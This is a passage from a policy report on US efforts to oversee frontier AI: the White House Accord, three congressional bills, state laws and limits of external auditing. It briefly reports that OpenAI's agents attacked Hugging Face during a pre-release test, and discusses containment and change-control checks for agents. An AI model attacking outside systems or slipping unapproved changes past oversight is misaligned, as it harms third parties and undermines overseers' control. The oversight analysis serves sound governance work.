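The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, promising internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the companies' commitments legal force.

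The Accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the White House published some for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

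The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist, and those standards will be the companies' own. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. Hiring an auditor is still useful, but it isn't evidence that a sandbox or permission system works until the auditor has tested the system and reported the result.

### Proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws.

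Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the checking. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, and would require models to meet government safety standards. The revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations but would set no binding federal safety standards.

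Testing before internal use matters because approval at release can come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release decision. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the weak isolation, but they would also have needed safe environments for their own tests, as the UK AI Security Institute learned in the same month.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, giving them a financial reason to contain tests. It would add civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim objects that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the emergency powers would begin almost immediately.

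| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it requires or would require |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Disclosure of a framework, and compliance with it; no particular limit or outside test |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, binding from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California, with a regulator that can add rules |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed into law in July 2026 | Annual independent audits of safety practices |
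| EU AI Act | Binding | Limits on risk, testing, and reports of serious incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Limits that the company defines, testing, and a report to the AI Office |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Companies' own control standards, and an outside auditor |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Independent checks and government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposed, in draft | Government standards, with evaluators inside companies |
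| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Independent evaluations, without binding federal safety standards |

### What stands in the way of outside checks

An outside auditor can find mistakes that a company has missed or has a reason to overlook, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic over its research threshold shows. But Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, and SB 53 also allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A large developer must explain its redactions and keep the full version for five years. Investigators could use that version later, but it isn't available to customers choosing a model today.

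Giving auditors more access creates a security risk, because an auditor who holds detailed test results or can read the model weights is another target for thieves. OpenAI wants federal standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Lehane argues these would be more consistent than separate state rules. Evaluators who work inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could examine secret material without taking it off the premises. They would still need enough independence to report unfavorable findings about people they work with every day.

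An auditor with full access may still examine only a sample. If one of a company's 200 connectors is dangerous and the auditor checks 20 at random, the chance of finding it is 10%. A program could instead compare every connector with an approved list, and the auditor could check that the program and the list are sound.

Few people have the expertise to do these audits. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it at each of the six Accord companies would take about 165 person-weeks, or more than three years of one person's time. The labor would cost little for companies of this size, but each assessment would cover only one question, and the reviewers have to understand unreleased research. The companies also had only four weeks after the deadlines were published to hire their auditors.

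Under the EU Code, companies should generally use qualified independent evaluators, but there is an exception for those that search properly and can't find any. The exception is practical, but new or difficult risks could get the least outside scrutiny because experts on them are the hardest to find. In 2026, California's legislature tried to build up the profession with two bills that went to the governor. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified assessors, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. Independence matters because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one who is too strict.

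Changes after approval are a harder problem than the shortage of auditors. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a substantially modified model, but the developer defines what counts as substantial in its own framework. Annual audits can also miss changes. If an auditor approves the biotechnology firm's agent in January and the firm adds the messaging connector in February, the claim about production data could stay false for eleven months before the next audit.

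Under the EU Code, companies must instead update their reports when something undermines their reasons for thinking a model is safe, including when the model gets new tools. This is better than updating on a fixed date if the company notices the change and understands its effects.

Small declines in safety can also add up. Lee and colleagues suggest supporting an update with evidence that the new version is no worse than the previous one. But if the tests can't detect a decline of less than one percentage point, ten updates could reduce safety by nearly ten points without failing a comparison. Developers can avoid this by also comparing each version with a fixed baseline.

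Auditors can't recheck a system after every change, so they should also test whether the company's change control works. At the biotechnology firm, an auditor could add a harmless, unapproved connector and see whether the agent stops.
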